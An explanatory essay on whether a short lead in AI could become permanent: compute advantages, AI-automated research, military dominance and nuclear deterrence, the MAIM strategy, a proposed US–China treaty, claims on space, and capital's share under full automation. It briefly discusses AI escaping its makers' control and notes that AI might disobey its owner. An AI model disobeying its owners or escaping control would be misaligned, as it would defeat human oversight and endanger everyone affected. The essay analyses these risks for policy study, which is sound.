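Large spending commitments also make the loop risky. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, with some payments due as late as 2045. That is 11 years of revenue at the rate it reported for October 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for this, and raises the concern that demand may be close to saturated. If growth stops, the company that committed the most money to staying ahead could be in the most trouble.

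A large advantage in computing power helps a great deal on average, but it doesn't guarantee first place. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, but Anthropic was earning more by the middle of 2026. Anthropic in turn spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A few months later, a Zhipu model reached the top of a ranking for programming by AI agents.

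The owners of data centres might keep their lead whichever laboratory is ahead. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, and Google competes with it. If Anthropic's models overtake Google's, Google recovers some of what it loses as a rival through its shares in Anthropic and its sales of computing power. The top of the index can therefore change every seven weeks while much of the money keeps going to the same few companies.

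### Is AI research speeding itself up yet?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Anthropic reported both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

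A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, and it is the kind of change one would expect to see early in an intelligence explosion. But Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The weak-links argument suggests why. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. Research would then go only about 35% faster. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over half of the work and do it in no time at all. (This leaves out whatever help AI gives with the rest, so the true speed-up could be larger.)

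Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A test Epoch ran in November is consistent with this. It tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Even a real acceleration would not necessarily widen anyone's lead. In RAND's analysis, the leader pulls away because its better AI helps it more than the follower's AI helps the follower. But a Chinese laboratory can now do its research with AI that is only a few months old, by using open models or renting American ones through a reseller. An American laboratory's advantage is therefore whatever its newest unreleased model can do that those models cannot, and there is no public measurement of that difference.

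### Why short leads now may not mean short leads later

American companies have 16 times as much computing power as their followers, which today gives them a lead of about 13 months in model quality. Followers then recover about half of that lead by copying the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. Under full automation, computing power would also determine how many AI workers each side could run. If both sides had equally good AI, the one with 16 times as many chips could run about 16 times as many workers. Distillation would let the follower match the quality of those workers but not their number. The gap between the best models, which people track most closely, could therefore close completely while an enormous difference in output remained.

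Copying might also get harder. Followers can train on the answers of American models because American companies sell access to them, which they do because they need the revenue to pay for chips. If a company kept its best system to itself, followers could no longer learn from that system's answers. A seven-month lag would matter far more if, as Kokotajlo expects, AI sped up the leader's research much more than the follower's copying.

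Some current evidence favours China instead. Stanford's 2026 report, as summarised by MeriTalk, finds that China leads in installing industrial robots, and Heffernan thinks it is building power infrastructure for data centres especially quickly. Both could matter a great deal under full automation, though they do little for a country's place on an index of AI models. Chips also become outdated within several years, so the United States would have to keep replacing its stock to stay ahead, and would need the factories and power stations to do it.

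## Could a lead in AI become military dominance?

A lead of a few months could have permanent results if the leader used it to disarm everybody else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called a lead that large a "decisive strategic advantage". A country with this advantage could force its rivals to obey, including those with nuclear weapons, whereas the leading country in Davidson's scenario outgrows the rest of the world peacefully.

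### Why a front-runner might win everything

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. For Bostrom, the main question is how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compared with how far behind the next project is. If the follower is six months behind and the transition takes six weeks, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If the transition takes ten years, the two projects go through it together for nearly all of that time. Katja Grace's summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), includes a case in between, in which progress keeps accelerating and a follower that starts only slightly later can still be far less capable when the leader finishes.

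A leader with this advantage might not use it. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to create a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making body able to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A group might hold back because people often avoid large gambles even when the odds favour them, and because its members may fear that one of them will seize control.

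In an opposing view included in Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread, because a small group that gets ahead still does less research than the rest of the world and usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to compete with everyone else, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

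The jump would not have to be as large now. A 10,000-fold jump from $1 billion reaches $10 trillion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, or nearly $40 billion a year at that rate, so it would need only about a 250-fold jump to reach $10 trillion. But that is only about a tenth of world output. Christiano also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose a fight with it.

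### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that applies Bostrom's idea to the United States and China. He compares superintelligence with the technology that decided the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and predicts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI improved itself quickly enough, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

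He imagines AI compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, slightly more than ten times the normal rate. At ten times the normal rate, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War. The current American lead over China, roughly nine months, would equal seven and a half years. For nine months to equal 20 years, military research would have to run about 27 times as fast as it does today.

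Some of his other expectations have held up well since 2024. AI has begun to automate software engineering, and AI companies' revenue has grown very rapidly. His expectations about China were less accurate. He thought China's older chip-making technology would be good enough to compete, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. American companies now have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. He also expected China to keep up by stealing secrets, but Chinese developers seem to have done much of this through distillation instead.

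The military claim is untested because superintelligence does not exist. America's lead in today's AI has not visibly changed its military balance with China, but this is only weak evidence against a forecast about much more capable systems.

### Turning better AI into usable force

The forecast would come true only if the leader had a large enough lead, enough time to turn it into deployed forces, a way to avoid nuclear retaliation, and the will to act.

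Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the gap would have to open very suddenly for a lead in AI to become military dominance. If AI improved military power gradually, rivals could build similar systems, or interfere once they saw that the leader was heading toward dominance. A gradual lead could still become decisive if nobody interfered, but they think that unlikely.

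Weapons also take time to build. The stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad in 1991 had first flown ten years earlier. AI might design a better weapon in a week, but the leader would still need factories to make thousands of copies. Davidson thinks industry could double once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, if two countries began with the same number of factories, a nine-month head start would give the leader about 68% more than its rival. That would help in a long war but would hardly make resistance hopeless.

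Aschenbrenner argues that the first superintelligent systems might avoid the delay of building new weapons by hacking an enemy's forces to shut them down. But the leader would have to defeat many separate systems at almost the same time, without a full rehearsal, and the enemy would probably have been using good AI to find its own weaknesses. Christiano thought a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

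Even overwhelming force may not bring control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The comparison is useful but a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, because a country that wants to stay ahead forever doesn't have to govern its rivals. It might only have to keep destroying their largest data centres, which is much easier.

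### Getting round nuclear retaliation

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China and Russia have nuclear weapons. Each can threaten to destroy American cities even after losing most of its forces, so a country that led in AI could dominate them only if it removed that threat. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove it by finding hidden weapons and improving missile defence.

An attack by the leader would have to succeed almost completely. Suppose a country has ten hidden launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten, and about a 40% chance of leaving at least one to fire back. The chances might not be independent, because a method that finds one launcher may find them all, but then a single mistake about the method could leave them all intact.

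Missile defence has a similar problem, because even a system that stops 99% of warheads would let five out of 500 through. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. Most were drones or cruise missiles, which are slower than ballistic missiles. When Iran fired several hundred ballistic missiles in June 2025, Israeli officials put their defences' success rate at about 86%.

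AI would help the defender as well. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, predicts that AI will speed up the old contest between hiding nuclear weapons and finding them, but not end it. Better sensors would help the finder, while convincing decoys and false data would help the hider. Any advantage might be brief, and the side that had it might not know it did.

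A leader in AI could win by threats alone only if the rival believed its own weapons were useless. To prove this, the leader would have to reveal something about how it planned to defeat those weapons, and the rival could then start fixing the weakness.

This doesn't rule out a technology that would make nuclear weapons useless. But it suggests that a large lead in AI would not be enough for military dominance, and that a cautious country in the lead would need extraordinary confidence in a system it could never fully test.

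### What America did with its nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Those four years are the closest thing to a historical test of Bostrom's idea, and the United States did not come to dominate the world during them.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, about a month after Hiroshima the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, when the country had enough material for one or two. Official figures released decades later show nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. In early 1947, probably none of the bombs in the stockpile was fully assembled.

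Delivering the bombs was just as hard. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes the US atomic monopoly as largely a "paper tiger". In 1947 the new Strategic Air Command had 22 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs, and half the people it needed. Its war plan that year called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities and assumed a stockpile of at least 100, but the stockpile was barely 50 in June 1948. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions because their aircraft lacked the range to return. Others had such poor target information that they might not have found their targets.

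Secrecy made planning worse because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and told few officers about them. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the commission, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

The Soviet Union could also counter the American nuclear monopoly with conventional forces. By 1948, Battle writes, it had 175 divisions and another 75 from Eastern Europe, facing fewer than 20 Western divisions. The United States might have destroyed Soviet cities and still lost Western Europe. The monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin that June.

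The American government also lacked the will. Truman kept military budgets low, partly because he feared that rearming would provoke a war. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both at times favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the inspections were working.

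The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly by the time it built a force that could have carried out its plans. Its later leads did not last either. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, notes that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American improvement, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles.

AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a monopoly more useful. AI could help with research, factories and planning, whereas an atomic bomb cannot help build the next one. A company can also copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns within days, while the United States took three years to assemble about 50 bombs. Carl Shulman (2011) argues that if AI greatly accelerated progress, gaps like those between the first nuclear powers would let the leader secure a monopoly with much less spending and loss of life than the United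 States would have faced in securing a nuclear one. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, three to eight years apart.

Other differences make an AI monopoly look weaker than the early US nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1948, but anyone who tried to dominate Russia or China now would face hundreds or thousands of them. Private companies also develop AI and sell it around the world, whereas the Manhattan Project had no commercial product. Unlike a bomb, AI might also disobey its owner.

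### Why rivals might not wait

A country that expected to lose everything if a rival built superintelligence would have a reason to act before the rival succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with espionage and covert interference, and attack data centres if necessary. Each state would know this and hold back. The three call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

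MAIM does not require anyone to be sure that superintelligence would defeat nuclear weapons, because a rival might reasonably decide that even a small chance was too dangerous to ignore. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, calls defeating those weapons "a high bar" but describes several ways a state might clear it.

The analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness, though. A country with well-hidden nuclear weapons can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival achieves AI dominance, because afterwards it may be too late. So a government has a reason to strike early if it isn't sure how close its rival is.

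A rival probably wouldn't be sure whether another country had built superintelligence. The Modern War Institute points out that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb by collecting radioactive particles from the air, and some senior officials still refused to believe the Soviets had one. Superintelligence would leave no such particles, so a rival might miss its arrival completely or attack over a false alarm.

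Sabotage might also only delay the leader. If a country had 16 times as many AI chips as its rival and an attack destroyed half of them, it would still have eight times as many. Repeated attacks could do more, but each would risk a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on which actions would bring which responses, and by building data centres far from cities. These steps would make deterrence safer, but they wouldn't make it much easier to tell when a rival had gone too far.

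### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions people use to justify a race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing gives a rival reason to attack or to steal the technology. Good security reduces theft but gives the rival more reason to attack.

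A race could avoid this danger only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the leader had got, or thought it could still win. If the rival didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. They think the leader's progress would be nearly impossible to hide given the size of the project, and that if the rival still thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

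They also argue that a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. An advantage that appeared suddenly enough to be decisive would leave little time to learn how to control the system. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country, so a democracy that won the race could cease to be a democracy.

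They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should then hold back too if

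10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 11%. That is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

But they chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and small changes to them alter the result a lot. The table keeps their values for the cases where both sides hold back and where both race, and changes the others.

| Value of racing alone | Value of holding back alone | Confidence in the rival needed before holding back |
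|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 12 | 0 | no level is enough |

In the last row, a government thinks it could win safely and prefers winning to a draw, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a race is self-defeating therefore depends on what leaders believe about war and loss of control, and those beliefs may be wrong. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is. In one of their examples, a government develops superintelligence despite a 10% chance of disaster because it sees a 20% chance that China will develop it otherwise.

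Inspection may also be harder than they expected. They thought a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors could watch it without exposing the rest of the economy. But in 2026, the leading AI companies use much the same chips and models to serve customers and to do AI research. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily.

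Mateusz also raises the possibility that superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage. A race to get it could then leave both countries with more dangerous weapons and a real risk of war, with neither able to win.

### The proposed agreement with China

The most detailed plan for avoiding the race is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. Its scenario, Plan A, describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it predicts they will do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

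Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies design or make them. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and large data centres' electricity use. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of these chips. Nearly all chips would go into data centres that both countries could inspect, and both would raise the permitted level of AI at the same speed.

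The other 1.5% matters because the plan assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would have about one sixty-sixth as much computing power as the open ones. The group calculates that the secret project would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, so the two countries would have to solve their safety problems before then. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, put the initial cost of the inspection equipment at less than $10 billion and say it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

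China might accept the deal because it is behind and the deal would let it catch up with the United States, which is also a good reason for Washington to refuse. Inspectors can't resolve this dispute over who should be ahead by counting chips. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many Americans would find it unacceptable to share algorithms and give Chinese companies time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

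The AI Futures Project thinks cheating would not be worthwhile for China, because it gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of success. A reader of the group's blog made the related objection that China would gain from slowing America down even if the secret project failed. This is true, but it doesn't mean America would lose by signing. An American government that feared losing control of its own AI would also gain from the delay.

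A signed deal might also collapse before the two countries had solved their safety problems. Alexander considers this the biggest risk of moving too slowly. He notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, although treaties between America and Russia limiting nuclear weapons lasted for decades.

Governments have taken much more modest steps so far. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments use these talks to prepare ways of checking each other's AI development, so that these are ready if they ever want a treaty.

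Plan A would prevent either the United States or China from dominating the other, but it might give both a lasting advantage over everyone else. Other countries would get access to the AI, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. In return, they would follow rules made by the United States and China. Alexander calls these other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

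## Could claims on space make a temporary lead permanent?

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A country that collected most of the rest would have enough energy to make any economy confined to Earth negligible by comparison. Davidson uses this fact in his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world to make a second argument, separate from the one about accelerating growth on Earth.

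He claims that a country could turn a temporary share of world output into a permanent one by claiming resources in space in the same proportion. He also claims that it could end up with a larger share than it started with, if arriving early let it take more than its proportion. He thinks this is plausible but leaves it open.

### Locking in a share

Suppose a country holds a quarter of the Earth's land, energy and minerals, and its technology gets 27 times as much out of them as other countries' technology does. It then produces 90% of world output. Once the others match its technology, each country's share of output equals its share of resources, so the leader's falls to 25%.

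Claims on space could make a temporary lead permanent. This table is based on the assumptions that output is proportional to resources and that Earth's resources are too small to matter once people are using the rest of the solar system.

| How countries divide space | Leader's share after others match its technology |
|---|---|
| They leave it alone | 25% |
| They claim it in proportion to output while the leader is ahead | 90% |
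| They wait until their technology is equal, then claim it in proportion to output | 25% |
| The leader takes 99% while it is ahead | 99% |

The second and third rows use the same rule at different times. A treaty that only postponed the claims could therefore remove the leader's permanent advantage, though the leader would have an obvious reason not to sign it.

The followers in the second row would still be extremely rich, because their 10% of the Sun's output is about 220 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But they would lose any prospect of catching up, or of defending themselves if the leader turned on them.

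Davidson assumes that raw materials don't run short. If any essential input stayed scarce, the extra energy would add much less to output. Full automation makes such a shortage less likely, because machines could also mine metals and build factories in space. But if people mostly wanted things that only the Earth has, such as a house near their friends, owning the rest of the solar system would matter less.

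### Could a leader take more than its share?

Davidson considers a country with 60% of world output. It might be expected to get about 60% of the new resources in space, especially if its rivals realised that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. He suggests that it might get more than that by reassuring them with a believable promise to respect their sovereignty. It might also reach the resources first, but whether that would help depends on how fast industry in space can grow.

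Rockets could never lift enough equipment from the Earth to surround the Sun, so the industry would have to build most of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could in principle copy itself, and *Von Neumann Probes* (2026) traces the idea from his theory to proposals for spacecraft. A NASA study in 1980 outlined a factory on the Moon that would start at about 100 tonnes and copy itself within a year.

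Nobody has built such a factory. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) says that none of our machines can grow as even the simplest bacterium does, and considers self-copying probes far beyond our present abilities. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build one soon. It is weaker evidence about a world with full automation, where factories on Earth could already be copying themselves, although they would still have to be adapted to vacuum, radiation and unfamiliar ores.

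The best-known calculation is *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford University. They imagine machines that mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors send back power for more mining, which produces more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines starting with one square kilometre of collectors could take Mercury apart in about 31 years, with most of the material coming out in the last few years.

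A head start can bring an enormous advantage under this kind of growth, but only if the growth is fast. An industry that starts at 100 tonnes must double about 62 times to reach the mass of Mercury. Suppose two countries send identical equipment there nine months apart (roughly the current American lead over China in AI), and their industries then grow at the same rate until they have used up the planet.

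| Time to double | Time to use up Mercury | Leader's share | Equipment the follower must send to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 62 years | 63% | 1.7 times the leader's |
| 3 months | about 15 years | 89% | 8 times |
| 1 month | about 5 years | 99.8% | 512 times |

If industry doubles once a year, the rate Davidson and Hadshar expect on Earth soon after AGI, a nine-month lead gives little advantage. The follower could make up for it by sending somewhat more equipment, and would have decades to do so. The leader would take nearly everything only if its industry doubled about once a month.

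Travel adds a delay. NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft took from August 2004 to March 2011 to reach orbit around Mercury because it flew a long route past several planets to save fuel. A more powerful rocket could make the trip in a few months, but a follower with a better rocket could also overtake a leader that left earlier.

Countries' shares of launch capacity are already far from proportional to their shares of world output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, yet in recent years SpaceX alone has launched more than four fifths of the mass put into orbit worldwide. SpaceX also bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 (Pirate Wires, 2026), so one company now has both the rockets and a leading AI laboratory. Most of what SpaceX launches is its own communications satellites, which shows that it can lift a lot but not that it could start a mine on Mercury.

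### Could a latecomer push the owner out?

Prasad and Welch thought that settling the Moon would be hard to reverse, but an industry on Mercury might be easy to reverse at first. Halfway through its 62 doublings, it would have used less than a billionth of the planet. Rivals could attack it while it was still small, or its launch sites and control centres on Earth. A leader would have to protect all of these for years, so its claim would depend partly on the military advantage that the claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

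Rivals would also have a good reason to attack. Collectors near the Sun block the light behind them, so a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would leave Earth in the dark unless its owner kept a gap open. Few governments would accept a promise to keep the gap open forever. A latecomer could also put its own collectors closer to the Sun and shade the leader's.

Distance would make owners much safer outside the solar system. But Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that if somebody conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response, and might decide it was somebody else's problem. If defending a star system is easier than attacking one, whoever settles it first may keep it permanently. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence.

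### Does the solar system lead to the galaxies?

Davidson thinks a country with more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly make sure it eventually controlled everything beyond. But Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that launching self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach would use only about six hours of the Sun's output. A follower with 10% of that output could therefore power the same programme in about 60 hours.

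To turn a 90% share of the solar system into a 90% share of the galaxies, the leader would have to stop other people's launches, or send its own probes much sooner or faster.

Leaving earlier helps little if a later probe is faster. Suppose one probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and another leaves a year later at 99.9%. The second overtakes the first after about 110 light years, a tiny fraction of our galaxy's width. It would reach Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away, more than 20,000 years before the first. Reaching the higher speed takes about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram. Collisions with dust are also more dangerous at that speed, so the faster probe might not survive the trip.

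*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects a superintelligence to reach the limits of technology much faster than it settles space. If so, a few months' lead in AI would end long before anyone had claimed most galaxies. But everyone would then have to compete by burning more fuel. Forethought worries that people could waste a large part of the resources they were racing to claim, and that the race would favour those who cared only about acquiring more. It is unsure how much energy anyone could waste this way.

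Governments have almost no physical reason to hurry to claim space. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but the philosopher Toby Ord has put the loss at about one part in five billion a year. Waiting a century to agree on a fair division would lose about one part in 50 million. Governments would rush because they feared that someone else would claim space first.

### What the treaty forbids

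Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes space, including the Moon and planets, "not subject to national appropriation", whether by claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. More than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a country cannot avoid the ban by having a company make the claim.

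The treaty doesn't explicitly address whether miners may keep what they extract. Pirate Wires has advertised an article that calls for ending the treaty on the grounds that it bans both ownership and extraction, but several governments interpret it as allowing extraction. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell resources they obtain in space, but specifies that this doesn't give the United States sovereignty over any place there. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020, also state that extraction is not in itself appropriation. Dozens of countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not.

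The distinction between owning a place and owning what one takes from it works reasonably well for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but not if a country takes the whole of Mercury. Under the treaty, countries also own whatever they launch or build in space, so a leader could surround the Sun with collectors it legally owned without claiming the Sun itself. Others could object that this was appropriation by use, and that it denied them the free access to space that the treaty promises. They would have a strong case, but no court could make the leader take the collectors down.

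A 1979 agreement on the Moon tried to go further by treating its resources as the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

A dominant country could also leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. The deep seabed may be a closer comparison, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes its minerals a common heritage too. The United States never ratified that convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law.

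The treaty would still have some use. A year's notice would give rivals some warning, and a breach would help them unite against the leader. The rules could restrain a country that still needed its allies' factories or chip-making machines, but would have much less effect on one that already produced 90% of world output. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) calls for new international frameworks to prevent conflict in space, mostly because of growing traffic and debris in orbit, and governments have yet to settle even those problems.

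### How AI 2040 shares out the galaxies

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, has an epilogue about dividing the universe. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the group moved this material out of the main text because it feared that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

The epilogue spreads the original claims widely by giving everyone tickets. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that each person's tickets would be worth, on average, a ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach. Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies range from about 4 billion, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, to Ord's 20 billion, so the average person's tickets would be worth between 40% of a galaxy and two galaxies. The epilogue also sets aside 10% of resources for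 people who behaved altruistically.

People can then sell their claims for assets on Earth. Those who were rich before AGI can buy other people's galaxies, and the epilogue acknowledges that this creates a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards.

A critic objected in July 2026 that this inequality comes from the decision to let people trade. Russia tried something similar in the 1990s by giving citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry. The critic also argued that much more than luxury is at stake, because the energy in a thousand galaxies could keep a person alive about a thousand times as long as the energy in one.

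The critic's preferred remedy was to ban people from selling these claims, borrowing against them or leasing them out for very long periods. Many countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and American law stops them from signing away their Social Security benefits. Another remedy was to hand out the resources within 1,000 light years now and decide later about each more distant shell. The AI Futures Project had itself suggested a waiting period before people could sell, and discussed releasing 10% of resources immediately, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium.

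Whether the rich could buy many of the tickets depends on the price. The reader who estimated the tickets' value doubted it, because there might not be enough money on Earth. If 90% of the world's 8 billion people sold for $25,000 each, the buyers would need $180 trillion, more than a third of all private wealth today. At $1,000 each, they would need about $7 trillion, which the world's billionaires could already pay. People with a comfortable income might refuse to sell at that price. But the Russian vouchers sold cheaply partly because most holders had no idea what to do with them, and a distant galaxy is even harder to use.

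The critic seems right that equal claims won't stay equal if people hold very unequal wealth and can sell to anyone. But a ban on sales would prevent someone who didn't care about galaxies from exchanging one for something they wanted now. It also wouldn't keep later generations equal, since an only child would inherit as much as ten siblings elsewhere had to share. Later rounds of allocation could correct some of this, but one reply to the critic pointed out that people might then make copies of themselves to claim more.

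Any of these schemes would also need someone to enforce it across enormous distances. A supplement to AI 2040 suggests putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves for another star, to stop the settlers from seizing what belongs to others. In Forethought's more developed version, the nightwatchman would stay powerful enough to overrule everyone in its star system and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself, but would otherwise let the settlers govern themselves.

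If this worked, it could protect a small owner from a large one, which ordinary force would not. It would also protect the division of property people had chosen at the start, even if it was unfair. Forethought accepts that bad rules could become permanent and that a shared fault could disable every nightwatchman at once. It suggests letting legitimate authorities update the rules, and says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

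## If machines replace labour, does wealth stay with those who own capital at the start?

Plan A would let people sell their claims on galaxies, so who ended up owning the universe would depend on whose fortunes had grown most by the time of the sale. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that a shortage of workers has so far kept the owners of capital from growing steadily richer relative to everyone else, and that full automation would end that shortage.

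### Why more machines have meant higher wages

Trammell and Patel compare capital to wells in a desert. An owner who digs another well has more water to sell and gets richer. But if all the owners dig until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the supply grows, so their combined income drops while everyone else gets cheap water.

Machines have needed people to run them. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so extra hammers earn their owners less and less, while people who can swing them become more valuable. When the rich saved more, they therefore lowered the return on their own capital and raised other people's wages.

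How strong this effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is constant at σ, and capital per worker grows m times while technology stays the same, then

C/W = (C₀/W₀) × m^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here C is the total income of capital owners, W is total wages, and C₀ and W₀ are their starting values. If capital starts with 40% of income, C₀/W₀ is two thirds. Suppose each worker then has ten times as much capital. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so C/W falls to one fifteenth and the capital share to about 6%. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, and the capital share rises to about 68%.

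| Elasticity | Capital share after a tenfold increase in capital | Total income of capital owners | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | falls by three quarters | 2.4 times as high |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 68% | 5.9 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

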